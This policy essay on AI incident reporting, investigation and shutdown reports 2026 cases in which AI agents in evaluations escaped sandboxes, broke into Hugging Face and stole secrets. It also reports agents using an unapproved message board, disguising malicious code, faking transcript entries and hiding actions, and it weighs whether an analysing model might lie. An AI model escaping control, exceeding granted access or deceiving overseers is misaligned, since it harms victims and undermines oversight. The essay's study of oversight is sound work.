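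A legislator who wants to add near misses has to decide which outcome the event must have come close to. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, defines a near miss as an event that could have resulted in real-world harm but didn't. The US agencies define it as an event that could have become a control incident. The message board was therefore a near miss under Wei and Heim's definition, but the agencies would class it as a control incident.

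Adding the words "or near miss" to SB 53 would extend the law to events that nearly killed someone or nearly caused a billion dollars in damage. The Hugging Face incident might qualify, because agents with administrative access could perhaps have tampered with models that many organisations download, but the false tip to the Philadelphia police wouldn't. That seems about right for a law on catastrophic risk, although a company could still dispute how close an event came to causing such harm.

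California and New York do not exclude internal failures from reporting, though GovAI's recommendation might suggest that they do. The definition of catastrophic risk includes a model's development and storage, and the reporting form must include whether the incident involved internal use. A fatal accident in a laboratory would be reportable. Most internal failures still fall outside the rules because reporting requires injury or enormous damage, and an agent that escapes from a test usually hurts nobody. Naming training and evaluation explicitly would help more in the EU, where the research exclusion leaves real doubt about whether internal failures are covered.

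### Too many reports

The Frontier Model Forum objects to a broad trigger mainly because officials would receive so many reports that they would miss the important ones. Vague definitions would add to the problem, because each company would interpret them differently and nobody could compare the resulting reports.

The numbers from 2026 support the worry. By September, companies and researchers were sorting through tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. If developers sent 20,000 of them to a state office with ten analysts, each reading ten reports a day, the office would need 200 working days to read them all, and a warning like the one of 27 June would probably have been among them.

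One option is to require reports only of grave events. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a proposal to require reports of deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, and to make reports of near misses and operational failures voluntary. This would keep the number of reports manageable, but reporting the Hugging Face break-in might well have been voluntary.

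A better trigger would be narrow without depending on injury. For example, a law could require a report whenever a developer's agent gains unauthorised access to somebody else's computers. Engineers can usually establish this quickly, without estimating catastrophic risk. This rule would have covered the Hugging Face incident and all four of Anthropic's break-ins, but not the police tip or the visa forms, which went through public websites. Judging by the known cases, it would have produced a handful of reports in 2026. Near misses could go into the quarterly summaries of internal risk that California requires from large developers and New York will require from January, so officials could look for patterns without handling each one as an emergency. Quarterly reporting would have been too slow to stop the July break-in, but requiring urgent reports of every odd event would create the flood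 that the forum fears.

The forum also argues that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if the rules assume that a company has already found the root cause. That is a fair warning to legislators but a weak criticism of the existing laws, because California and New York require only a short statement that the developer can amend, and the European code separates the first report from the final one. A company that knows it has had a serious incident can fill in four fields within 72 hours, even if it is still looking for the cause.

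### Self-incrimination and safe harbours

A candid report may include what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers already knew. Hoefer observes that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would want this information. US companies, unlike individuals, have no constitutional right against self-incrimination, so any protection has to come from legislation.

The state laws keep journalists and competitors from obtaining reports through public records requests, but they offer no immunity. In New York, the office that receives a report must consider passing it to the attorney general, who can sue the developer for penalties. The developer can also still be liable under other laws. A company's lawyers will therefore want to write as little as possible, and the requirement for "a short and plain statement" lets them do so.

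*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that RAISE gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting. The small fines strengthen that incentive, because a developer that expects a report to lead to an expensive lawsuit might rationally prefer to risk a $1 million fine.

A safe harbour would change that calculation by legally protecting those who report promptly and candidly. GovAI recommends piloting one. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, an earlier proposal from the AI policy think tank IAPS, suggests protecting companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme.

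US aviation has run a version of this for decades. Pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before analysing the reports. If the aviation regulator separately learns of an unintentional violation, it generally waives the penalty for a pilot who reported it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes. This exclusion of serious harm seems worth copying, as does having reports collected by a body that doesn't punish anyone.

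AI is a harder case because there are only a few frontier developers. Removing a company's name from a report won't hide its identity if no other company has a model like the one described. The protection also needs limits to protect victims. If a safe harbour removed all liability, OpenAI could have reported the July break-in and left Hugging Face to pay for the clean-up. It would be more reasonable to protect only the report. A victim could still sue using server logs and other evidence, but not the developer's own account. This would reassure developers less than full immunity would, and nobody knows whether it would be enough to make them candid, so a pilot would be a good way to start.

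### Dangerous details

Reports can also contain information that helps attackers. A full description of a jailbreak may be enough to repeat it, and an account of how an agent escaped may expose a flaw that other companies haven't fixed. California's legislature gave this as a reason for exempting reports from public records law.

The danger is real but easier to manage than self-incrimination. The first report doesn't need to include working instructions, and engineers can hand over the technical details later through a more secure channel. California limits access to reports about internal use to staff with a specific need to know, and New York has a similar rule. Each additional recipient adds some risk, and by 2027 one serious incident could require separate reports to three states and the EU, with a copy to Washington if Michael's process is running. *New York Could Share Frontier AI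 Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports over a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

Secrecy can also leave other developers without a useful warning. California's yearly summaries will be anonymous and will combine many incidents, and the first is not due until January 2027. A developer with a flaw that another company has already reported could wait a year for a warning too general to act on. GovAI notes that the EU system doesn't require developers to routinely share lessons across the industry either. A regulator could promptly describe the flaw to other developers without naming the company that reported it.

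### Open models and agents outside the laws

Both state laws depend on the developer being able to learn what its model has done. Matias and Zhang point out that developers often can't do this with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If a criminal runs a downloaded model on a private server, the developer sees nothing, so the reporting period never starts. Whoever runs the model may know everything but has no duty to report under either law unless they are also a frontier developer.

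The computing threshold leaves out other systems. In June, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm, a program that spreads itself between devices, and that the worm could adapt its strategy as it spread. Matias and Zhang consider this more worrying than the summer's escapes from laboratories. If the models behind such a worm were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, neither SB 53 nor RAISE would require any developer to report an attack, even a fatal one. California encourages reports about smaller models but doesn't require them.

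The threshold also measures something fixed during training, while the danger from an agent depends heavily on its tools and surroundings. The same model could summarise meeting notes in one company and control payments in another. Matias and Zhang would therefore base the rules on how autonomously a system acts, where it operates and which tools it can use, and extend the duty to report to every company that supplies or deploys it. This would include the people most likely to notice a failure. But many more companies would have to report, including many with no lawyers or security staff, so Matias and Zhang also want common standards and ways to make reporting cheaper.

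California must review every year how its law defines the models and developers it covers, and the first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The law doesn't require reviewers to reconsider what counts as a critical safety incident.

Members of the public can already report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, and New York's office must offer the same option. A hospital or a hacked company could use it to report a model that its developer can't monitor. But officials in both states must review reports from developers, while reviewing those from the public is optional. A victim may also not know whose agent attacked it. GovAI wants more reliable ways to trace an agent to the company responsible, which would help with hosted models but much less with a downloaded copy whose user doesn't want to be found.

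## Who should investigate, and what evidence must be kept?

A developer can report an incident within 72 hours without knowing why it happened. A root-cause investigation can take months and relies on evidence that the developer usually holds and may lose within days. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI investigated itself and also let in three outside researchers, who later described in detail what they could not establish.

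### What investigators need

The most basic evidence is a full record of what the agents did, along with their chain of thought if they write one. A log of actions can show that an agent uploaded a malicious file, and the chain of thought may show whether the agent recognised that this was outside its task. Companies routinely delete such records to save storage and protect users' privacy. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read US officials' email. Microsoft could not prove how they had obtained the key, partly because it had not kept logs from the likely time of the theft. Records can also be lost while an agent is still working, because resetting its container (the sealed-off environment it runs in) to an earlier state can erase the record of its latest actions. This happened to many of the July agents.

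Investigators also need the exact version of the model, including its weights, instructions, tools, settings and filters. One of the models in the July tests was GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had deliberately switched off the filters that stop it from helping with hacking. Anyone who tried to reproduce the events with the public version would probably have seen its filters block much of the attack. The exact version may be lost, because developers replace versions often and somebody may want to delete the model after a dangerous failure.

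To learn how training produced a behaviour, investigators need the training data, the rules for rewarding the model, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. For example, nobody could have discovered from the finished model alone that unauthorised communication between OpenAI's agents became more common during training. But each checkpoint contains a full set of weights, so developers have a reason to keep only a few to save storage space.

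Staff know things that may not be in any log, such as why the people on call on 27 June let the evaluation run. They forget, change jobs and choose their words more carefully once lawyers are involved.

Rerunning the model is the best way to test an explanation. In July, about 1,200 agents were exchanging messages, so rerunning one agent alone would show little. Investigators would need many copies of the model, enough computing power to run them, and a replica of the original test environment, including its flaws, with no internet connection. OpenAI had good reason to repair those flaws within days, and once they are repaired, a replica is much harder to build unless someone has saved the original environment.

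### Preservation before interpretation

Responders should save all this before they decide what went wrong, because their first explanation is often mistaken and affects what they think is worth keeping. On 5 July, OpenAI's responders thought a server had been compromised, so they saved its storage. On that theory, nobody had a reason to save anything about the agents' training. In September, Anthropic was able to correct its July account of its own incidents because it still had the transcripts.

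When saving evidence conflicts with preventing harm, US air-accident rules sensibly put preventing harm first. An airline must preserve the wreckage and recordings until investigators take charge, and it may move wreckage only to rescue people, protect the public or prevent further damage to the wreckage. CoSAI's advice to copy a model's weights before containing an incident suits a slow failure, such as poisoned data. If an agent is breaking into a hospital's network, responders should stop it immediately and then save whatever evidence is left.

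Preservation also has to be automatic. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and nobody switched it off in time, so it recorded over the emergency. An AI company's software could suspend all routine deletion as soon as a monitor raises a serious alert. A false alarm would use some storage and keep some private data longer, but nobody would have to stop work.

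Some of the evidence belongs to the victim, who can't save it without knowing about the incident. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke into a statistics portal used by Australia's social services agency in June, and that OpenAI learned of this only in August. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company did not notify him until 10 September, when it wrote to a general government inbox. By then, any records the agency still had of the break-in were over two months old.

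The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill two U.S. House members introduced in July, would require large developers to keep forensic records, including model weights and telemetry (automatic measurements of what a system is doing), according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Those records would help investigators establish what happened and rerun the model. Investigators would also need the model's training records to explain how it came to behave that way.

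### The METR and Redwood Research inquiry

The outside inquiry at OpenAI had three investigators. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests what frontier models can do on their own, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, appeared on 26 August 2026, the same day as OpenAI's own.

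OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly every transcript the investigators read dated from 7 July or later, so they mostly studied about a week. The period left out the agents' use of message boards in training since May and the theft of OpenAI's own secrets on 19 July.

The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and, added by OpenAI, whether the benchmark itself had contributed. Everything else was out of scope, including whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern and how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. The investigators could report the agents' stated reasons, but they could not examine how training had produced the behaviour.

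#### Money and redactions

METR took no payment but used OpenAI's models for free, and the investigators estimate that this usage was worth about $400,000. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public, although the investigators were free to describe the general terms of the arrangement. Their private report to OpenAI included more than 100 passages of raw chain of thought. OpenAI let them publish 30 and made them paraphrase others. It also removed some context about how the main model had been trained and used.

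One of the terms requires a statement at the top of the report indicating whether OpenAI removed anything important that the text doesn't acknowledge. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI did not. OpenAI also commented on the draft's structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made changes in response. They write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their judgement calls, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

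#### Incomplete records

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. By the end of it, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face. The investigators weren't sure how complete the set was, so during their second visit they began tracing messages on the agents' message board back to the agents that had written them, and found that most of those agents were missing from the set. OpenAI repeated the analysis on a larger sample and found that the set contained only about 30% of the relevant activity.

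OpenAI then ran a simpler search for any agent that had used the board, collected 1,196 transcripts, and invited the investigators back. The final set of about 1,300 transcripts covered just over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. OpenAI deserves credit for supplying the additional transcripts. But if the inquiry had ended on schedule, its conclusions would have been based on less than a third of the evidence, which OpenAI had selected to fit its existing view of the incident.

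The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them. They had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and had to request data from the company. They also couldn't question the main model or run it in new situations, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and restricted access. The company said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. These measures contained the model well and presumably preserved its weights, but they ruled out the most direct test of any explanation.

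#### Using a suspect as the analyst

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators gave much of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. These analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages.

The analysis agents' work was often poor. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent disguised malicious code as a routine test, and the analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent reviewed the case and suggested that the first analysis agent might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the code.

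Because of the gaps in the records and their dependence on Sol, Wijk and colleagues could not rule out several possibilities:

- Agents might have altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. The investigators think this unlikely, but agents had gained administrator access to the system by the day before.
- Agents might have falsified their own transcripts without leaving a trace. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, all of them small and obvious tests, and a subtler fake would have been harder to find.
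- Agents might have deceived people more seriously than the known examples suggest, especially if they did so only a few times.
- Sol might have lied in its analysis or deliberately slanted it. The investigators noticed no lies, but were not confident that they would have caught one.

### METR's proposal

METR had published its own plan for such investigations the day before it reached the agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log incidents of agent misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. It wants independent researchers to lead those investigations or at least review them closely.

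The proposal grew out of a pattern that METR had already documented. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 covers 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping test environments, inventing results or hiding what they had done. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the report.

METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. If each took three people two months, investigating all 44 incidents would take 22 person-years, so it makes sense to reserve full investigations for a few. The log would cover the rest, and if companies recorded the same details each time, it could provide a breakdown by type and severity, which was missing for the tens of thousands of episodes under review in September. Deciding which incidents are gravest needs care, because a company that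 ranked them by the damage done would have logged the unapproved message board in late May and probably looked no further.

The inquiry at OpenAI fell well short of the access METR had asked for.

| METR's proposal | The inquiry at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Possible with Sol, but not with the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments themselves | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
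| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar incidents | Out of scope |
| Retrain without parts of the data to see what changes (an ablation test) | Out of scope |

The last two rows matter most for finding the root cause. An ablation test could show that a behaviour disappears when a particular set of training tasks is left out, which is much stronger evidence than an agent's stated reasons. This test is also the most expensive item, because it requires retraining at least part of the model.

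### Three ways to organise an inquiry

A developer's staff know the system best and can start investigating on the day of the incident, but they work for the organisation with the most to lose. A company can correct itself in good faith, as Anthropic did in September, but outsiders cannot tell whether the corrected account is complete.

Invited outsiders have less to lose from an unflattering finding, and they can still start quickly. The three investigators were at OpenAI ten days after the alert of 19 July. But the company chooses whom to invite and what to show them, and it can refuse next time. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* praised the investigators but criticized OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent inquiry. The commenter wanted investigators to have the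 kind of access that air-accident investigators get, by law if necessary. The criticism is slightly harsh, because OpenAI eventually supplied most of the missing transcripts, but the objection to OpenAI controlling the terms is fair.

The White House's Super Intelligence Force is now pushing for a more permanent arrangement and has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Auditors who already know a company's systems could begin an investigation without first working out what data exists. But they would be investigating a client that pays them, a conflict of interest METR avoided by taking no fee.

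A statutory body would have legal powers of its own. The usual model is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents. It can compel evidence but cannot punish anyone. US law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, although lawyers may use the underlying facts. The aim, as with safe harbours, is to encourage candour.

Senator Ed Markey's bill of September 2026 would create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. As Johnson describes it, the board would have five members serving five-year terms, with no more than three from one party. It could subpoena witnesses and would employ engineers and forensic experts. It would examine near misses as well as completed attacks, and would not assign legal fault or liability.

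| | Company's own inquiry | Invited outsiders | Statutory board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the questions | The company | The company and the investigators, by agreement | The board, within the limits of its statute |
| What investigators can see | Whatever the company kept | Whatever the company agrees to show | Whatever the board can compel |
| Who controls publication | The company | The investigators, subject to redactions | The board, subject to secrecy laws |

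Markey's board would review hacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure, a narrower scope than its name suggests. It's debatable whether Hugging Face counts as either, though the board might still examine the July break-in through its power to study weaknesses in the AI supply chain. A blackout caused by a bad forecast, or a pathogen made with a chatbot's help, would fall outside the board's reviews because neither would involve a hack. A board meant for catastrophic failures would need a mandate based on the harm, whatever its cause.

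The United States has tried something similar for major cyber incidents. In 2021, President Joe Biden ordered a review board modelled on the NTSB (PubKGroup's *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents*). The Cyber Safety Review Board had no subpoena power and published only three reports, but one of them shows how outside investigators can help correct the record. Microsoft had published a theory of how hackers got its signing key in 2023, and later told the board that the theory was inaccurate. It corrected its public account only after the board had repeatedly asked about it. In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members while they were examining Chinese break-ins at US phone companies. A board created by statute, with fixed terms, would be harder to dismiss.

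Congress may also investigate. Johnson (2026) reports in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that House Democrats have signalled plans to do so. A committee with subpoena power could demand the logs that Anthropic declined to give Representative Casar. But hearings tend to focus on blame, and a committee has few people who could analyse a thousand transcripts. A bipartisan bill from November would create a cyber and AI review board, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*.

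### How far the aviation comparison holds

US civil aviation has more than a thousand accidents a year, mostly involving small aircraft, so investigators get plenty of practice and can see the same fault recur. Perhaps a dozen known AI break-ins have been serious enough for a full inquiry. Models also change quickly, and the developer may have retired the one that failed by the time a board reports. A finding about how companies isolate their tests would still be useful then, but one about that model's behavior might not be.

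Investigators who have an AI agent's weights and a replica of its environment could rerun the agent 500 times to see how often a fault occurs, whereas air-accident investigators can't repeat a crash that way. Reruns partly make up for the small number of incidents, provided that somebody preserved the evidence.

Trade secrets are a more serious obstacle than in aviation, because the information a developer most wants to hide is often what investigators most need. One of OpenAI's explicit redactions from the investigators' report concerned how the main model had been trained. Aircraft makers have secrets too, but the NTSB can examine them without publishing everything it sees. For example, the law lets it release transcripts of the relevant parts of cockpit voice recordings, but not the recordings themselves. An AI board could likewise read the training records in full and publish its conclusions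 about them. It would do better to examine model weights at the developer's site than to take copies, since a government office holding several companies' frontier models would be an obvious target for thieves.

Even a strong investigation board can only recommend changes. In February 2026, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told senators that the deadly January 2025 collision near Washington's Reagan airport would not have happened if a bill that was on hold in the House when she spoke had been law, according to Roll Call's *NTSB chair says Senate bill could have prevented DC air crash* (2026). An AI board would face the same problem unless another authority could require corrective action before a model returned to use.

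The comparison with air-accident investigation is weakest on the tools of analysis, because investigators of an AI failure may have to rely on the failed system's own account of it. A person would take about 100 hours to read a transcript of two million tokens, or roughly 1.5 million words, and one full-time reader would take about 65 years to read 1,300 of that length. Reading a random sample of 100 would still take three people about 20 months. If they found no hidden deception in the sample, it could still be present in up to about 3% of the 1,300, or nearly 40 transcripts, at the usual 95% confidence level.

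Investigators will therefore have to use models, but not necessarily the one they are investigating. A model from another developer would be less likely to share that model's tendencies, but the company under investigation may refuse to send its transcripts to a competitor. Investigators could avoid that problem by running an open-weight model on the company's own premises, though it would be less capable. They could also test whichever model they use by planting faked transcripts containing known misconduct and counting how many it finds. If it missed five out of 20, they would know not to rely heavily on its failure to find misconduct in the real transcripts.

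## Who can order a shutdown, and would it work in time?

Investigators can take months to find a cause, but somebody has to stop a dangerous model on the day it fails. That person needs both the authority and a working mechanism to shut it down.

### A graded set of steps

A complete shutdown is rarely the first thing to try. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, proposed that developers also prepare smaller measures. A deployment correction is any change a developer makes to a released model's availability or behaviour in response to danger. Their list begins with blocking particular users, followed by capping how often people can use the model, limiting its features and permitted uses, and finally shutting it down.

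A developer can combine these measures. In one hypothetical case, a company raises the number of prompts customers may send each hour, which unexpectedly makes long-running agents practical. Somebody then uses such agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old cap for everyone except customers it had already approved, such as emergency services.

Shutdowns also vary in severity. A developer can take the model off the market, cut power to the machines that run it, or destroy it along with its data. The table lists the main steps from mildest to most drastic, with rough estimates of how long each takes.

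| Step | Speed | Cost | Reversible? | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Seconds, if software does it | Low, though some honest users lose access | Yes | Developer or deployer |
| Limit features or tools | Minutes to hours | Some customers' products stop working properly | Yes | Developer, or a deployer for the tools it connected |
| Withdraw the model from customers | Hours | Lost sales and broken products | Yes, but customers may not come back | Developer, and any cloud company that resells the model |
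| Halt it everywhere, including internal work | Hours to days | All of the above, plus stalled research | Mostly | Developer's research and security teams, sometimes compute providers |
| Delete the weights | Hours, if staff know where every backup is | The cost of training, and the evidence | No | Developer's leadership, and anyone else with a copy |

Quarantining a model is usually better than deleting it, because deletion destroys what investigators would need to rerun it. OpenAI chose quarantine for its research model in July. A quarantined model is as inactive as a deleted one, provided nobody steals the files or the key. Deletion makes more sense when theft is the greater danger.

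### What agents and internal use changed

O'Brien and colleagues wrote about released models that customers reach through the developer's servers, but many of the worst incidents of 2026 involved no customer. Taking a product off the market would not have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they were running inside OpenAI's own tests. A halt now has to cover training runs, evaluations and any models derived from the dangerous one.

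Limits on autonomy and tools were two of many entries in the 2023 list, and they have become much more important. A model that can only write text can't break into anything by itself. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, immediately after the July incident. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly and then decided what could resume one workload at a time.

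Stopping an agent also doesn't undo what it has set up, so responders still have to clean that up. A sudden stop can also cause damage. For example, an agent halted halfway through moving a company's customer records might leave some missing from both the old database and the new one. Developers therefore need a way to pause an agent at a safe point, and a way to stop it immediately when there is no time to wait.

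### Authority inside the company

The people on call can act first. Under OpenAI's new rule, they must pause an activity if they can't clear a severe alert within 30 minutes. According to OpenAI's technical report on the July incident, the company is also building software that would terminate an evaluation if nobody answers the page, and a tool to halt every evaluation of a given type across the company.

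If staff had followed that rule on 19 July and recognised the alert as severe, they would have paused the activity about two hours before the agents read OpenAI's stored secrets. The pause would probably have prevented the theft, but it would have come six days too late to help Hugging Face.

Executives and boards work more slowly. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI's October 2025 commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware also let the committee halt a model's release. This process suits a release planned weeks ahead, but a committee can't meet every time an agent behaves oddly, especially on a weekend.

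The US agencies' October practices call for executives to take part personally in decisions to pause or restart a project. This needn't slow the first response if on-call staff can pause a run without approval and executives then decide whether the pause continues. Stopping should require less seniority than restarting. Otherwise an engineer on call at night has to defend the cost of stopping an expensive run, but has to explain letting it continue only if something goes wrong.

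### Cloud and compute providers

A compute provider can cut power to the machines, and its contract usually allows it to suspend a customer that endangers others. But it may see only that a customer's machines are busy, not which job is dangerous. Cutting power to all of them could shut down a hospital's service along with the dangerous job. Providers can respond effectively only if the developer tells them what to stop, or if the two have agreed beforehand on what the provider may do when it can't reach the developer. For this reason, O'Brien and colleagues recommend that compute providers adopt the same tools and procedures as developers.

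Cloud companies also sell access to other developers' models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Anthropic's Claude models, for example, so withdrawing a Claude model has to include removing it from their platforms.

California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, would have required shutdown switches at both AI developers and operators of large computing clusters. Developers of the largest models would have had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the model's training and every copy and derivative under their control. Cluster operators would have needed a similar ability to shut down the machines a customer was using to train or run a model. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. Including training now looks far-sighted, since the agents that escaped in 2026 were often in training or testing.

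### The European Commission

Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict the availability of a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it. For AI systems, the Act defines withdrawal as keeping a system from reaching the market, and recall as taking it back from those who already have it or disabling it. A provider that doesn't comply with a request faces the same maximum fine as one that fails to report.

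The Commission may act where it is "necessary and appropriate", a broad standard that doesn't require anyone to have been hurt. A panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a risk. The office can then demand documents and evaluate the model. It may also hold a structured dialogue with the provider before the Commission requests anything. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding.

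These steps make sense when it emerges over some weeks that a model gives too much help to people building weapons, but they are poorly suited to stopping an agent that is already inside somebody's network. The Act doesn't set a timetable for emergencies, and withdrawing the model from the European market would leave it running everywhere else.

The powers also took effect only on 2 August 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face. Even now they might not cover a similar case, because the Act's research exclusion may exempt internal models from orders to stop them, just as it may exempt them from the reporting duty.

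### US law and the June order

The US government forced a frontier model off the market in June 2026, although Congress has passed no law designed to stop one. The California and New York laws rely on published plans, reports and fines.

On 12 June, Anthropic announced that it had received an order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. According to the German broadcaster DW, the order also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic blocked every customer to be sure of complying. It understood that the government had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable, but considered the weaknesses minor.

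The graded approach broke down in this case. The order formally restricted only certain users, which is the mildest kind of step. But an AI company generally doesn't know the citizenship of its customers, much less that of the people using its customers' products, so the restriction became a complete withdrawal. O'Brien and colleagues had warned in 2023 that these indirect users would be hard to identify.

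On 30 June, 18 days after the order, Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls. The company restored access to Fable worldwide. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

The government never explained its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) concludes that it was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law lets the Commerce Department privately notify a company by letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to firms selling chips to China, but it had never before applied one to every foreigner in the world.

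The government had published neither the order nor its reasons, so outsiders could not tell whether the order was a safety measure or a punishment. The Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Just Security notes speculation that the government was targeting the company. An official who wanted to hurt a disfavoured company could use the same power in the same way.

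### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act, the House bill that would make developers keep forensic records, would also create an explicit power to order a shutdown. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). It would apply to companies earning at least $500 million a year from AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. The bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require those companies to keep the technical ability to cut off users, stop a model from answering and shut it down.

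The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consider basing these rules on a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", which closely follows the 2023 proposal. The framework's steps include slowing a model down, disabling one of its capabilities, and moving services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

After determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, the secretary could order a proportionate response, up to shutdown. The company would have to tell users, as far as practicable, how the order affects them. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also take the case to a federal appeals court, and Congress would receive a report on each order.

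Those provisions would have made the June order much easier to challenge. The definitions are weaker, because a covered incident includes any "loss-of-control scenario", in which an AI system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, that could describe a shopping assistant that starts seeking discounts the customer never asked for. That leaves the duty to respond proportionately as the main protection against abuse. An order also has no expiry date. Requiring a judge to renew it after a few days would still let officials act quickly, but would make it harder to keep a disfavoured company shut down for long.

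In other respects the power is too narrow. The secretary could give an order only after an incident, even with strong evidence that one was coming. The definition also excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", which may leave out the Hugging Face break-in. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the agents left the controlled environment, but making that argument would take time during an emergency. The text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in, so its drafters may not have had a laboratory escape in mind.

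Ignoring an order could cost a company $20 million a day. That is about 15 days' revenue from the technology for a company that just meets the revenue threshold, but less than four hours' revenue for one earning $50 billion a year, so the government might have to go to court to make the larger company comply.

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) argues that proposals for AI kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what would be shut off and when that would be justified. Rep. Ted Lieu's bill specifies who fairly well but is less clear on the other two. Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants Congress to pass the bill before the session ends, according to *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

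### When stopping is worth the cost

Whoever has the authority still has to decide whether an alert justifies using it. The figures in this example are invented. A company can halt its most capable model for one day at a cost of $2 million. If a certain alert is real, stopping now would avert $500 million of harm. The halt is worth its cost when the probability that the alert is real, multiplied by the harm averted, exceeds the cost of the halt:

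p × $500 million > $2 million, so p > 0.4%

The company should therefore stop even if it is 99% sure that the alert is false.

Suppose the company gets 200 such alerts a year. Halting for a day each time would cost $400 million and leave the model idle for more than half the year. The threshold for each alert is still 0.4%, and if every alert had exactly that chance of being real, the halts would avert $400 million of expected harm, equal to their cost. If the true chance was 0.1%, they would avert only $100 million, for a net loss of $300 million. No engineer can tell a 0.1% alert from a 1% alert in the middle of the night. After the first 50 false alarms, staff will probably stop halting the model for alerts, even when one is real.

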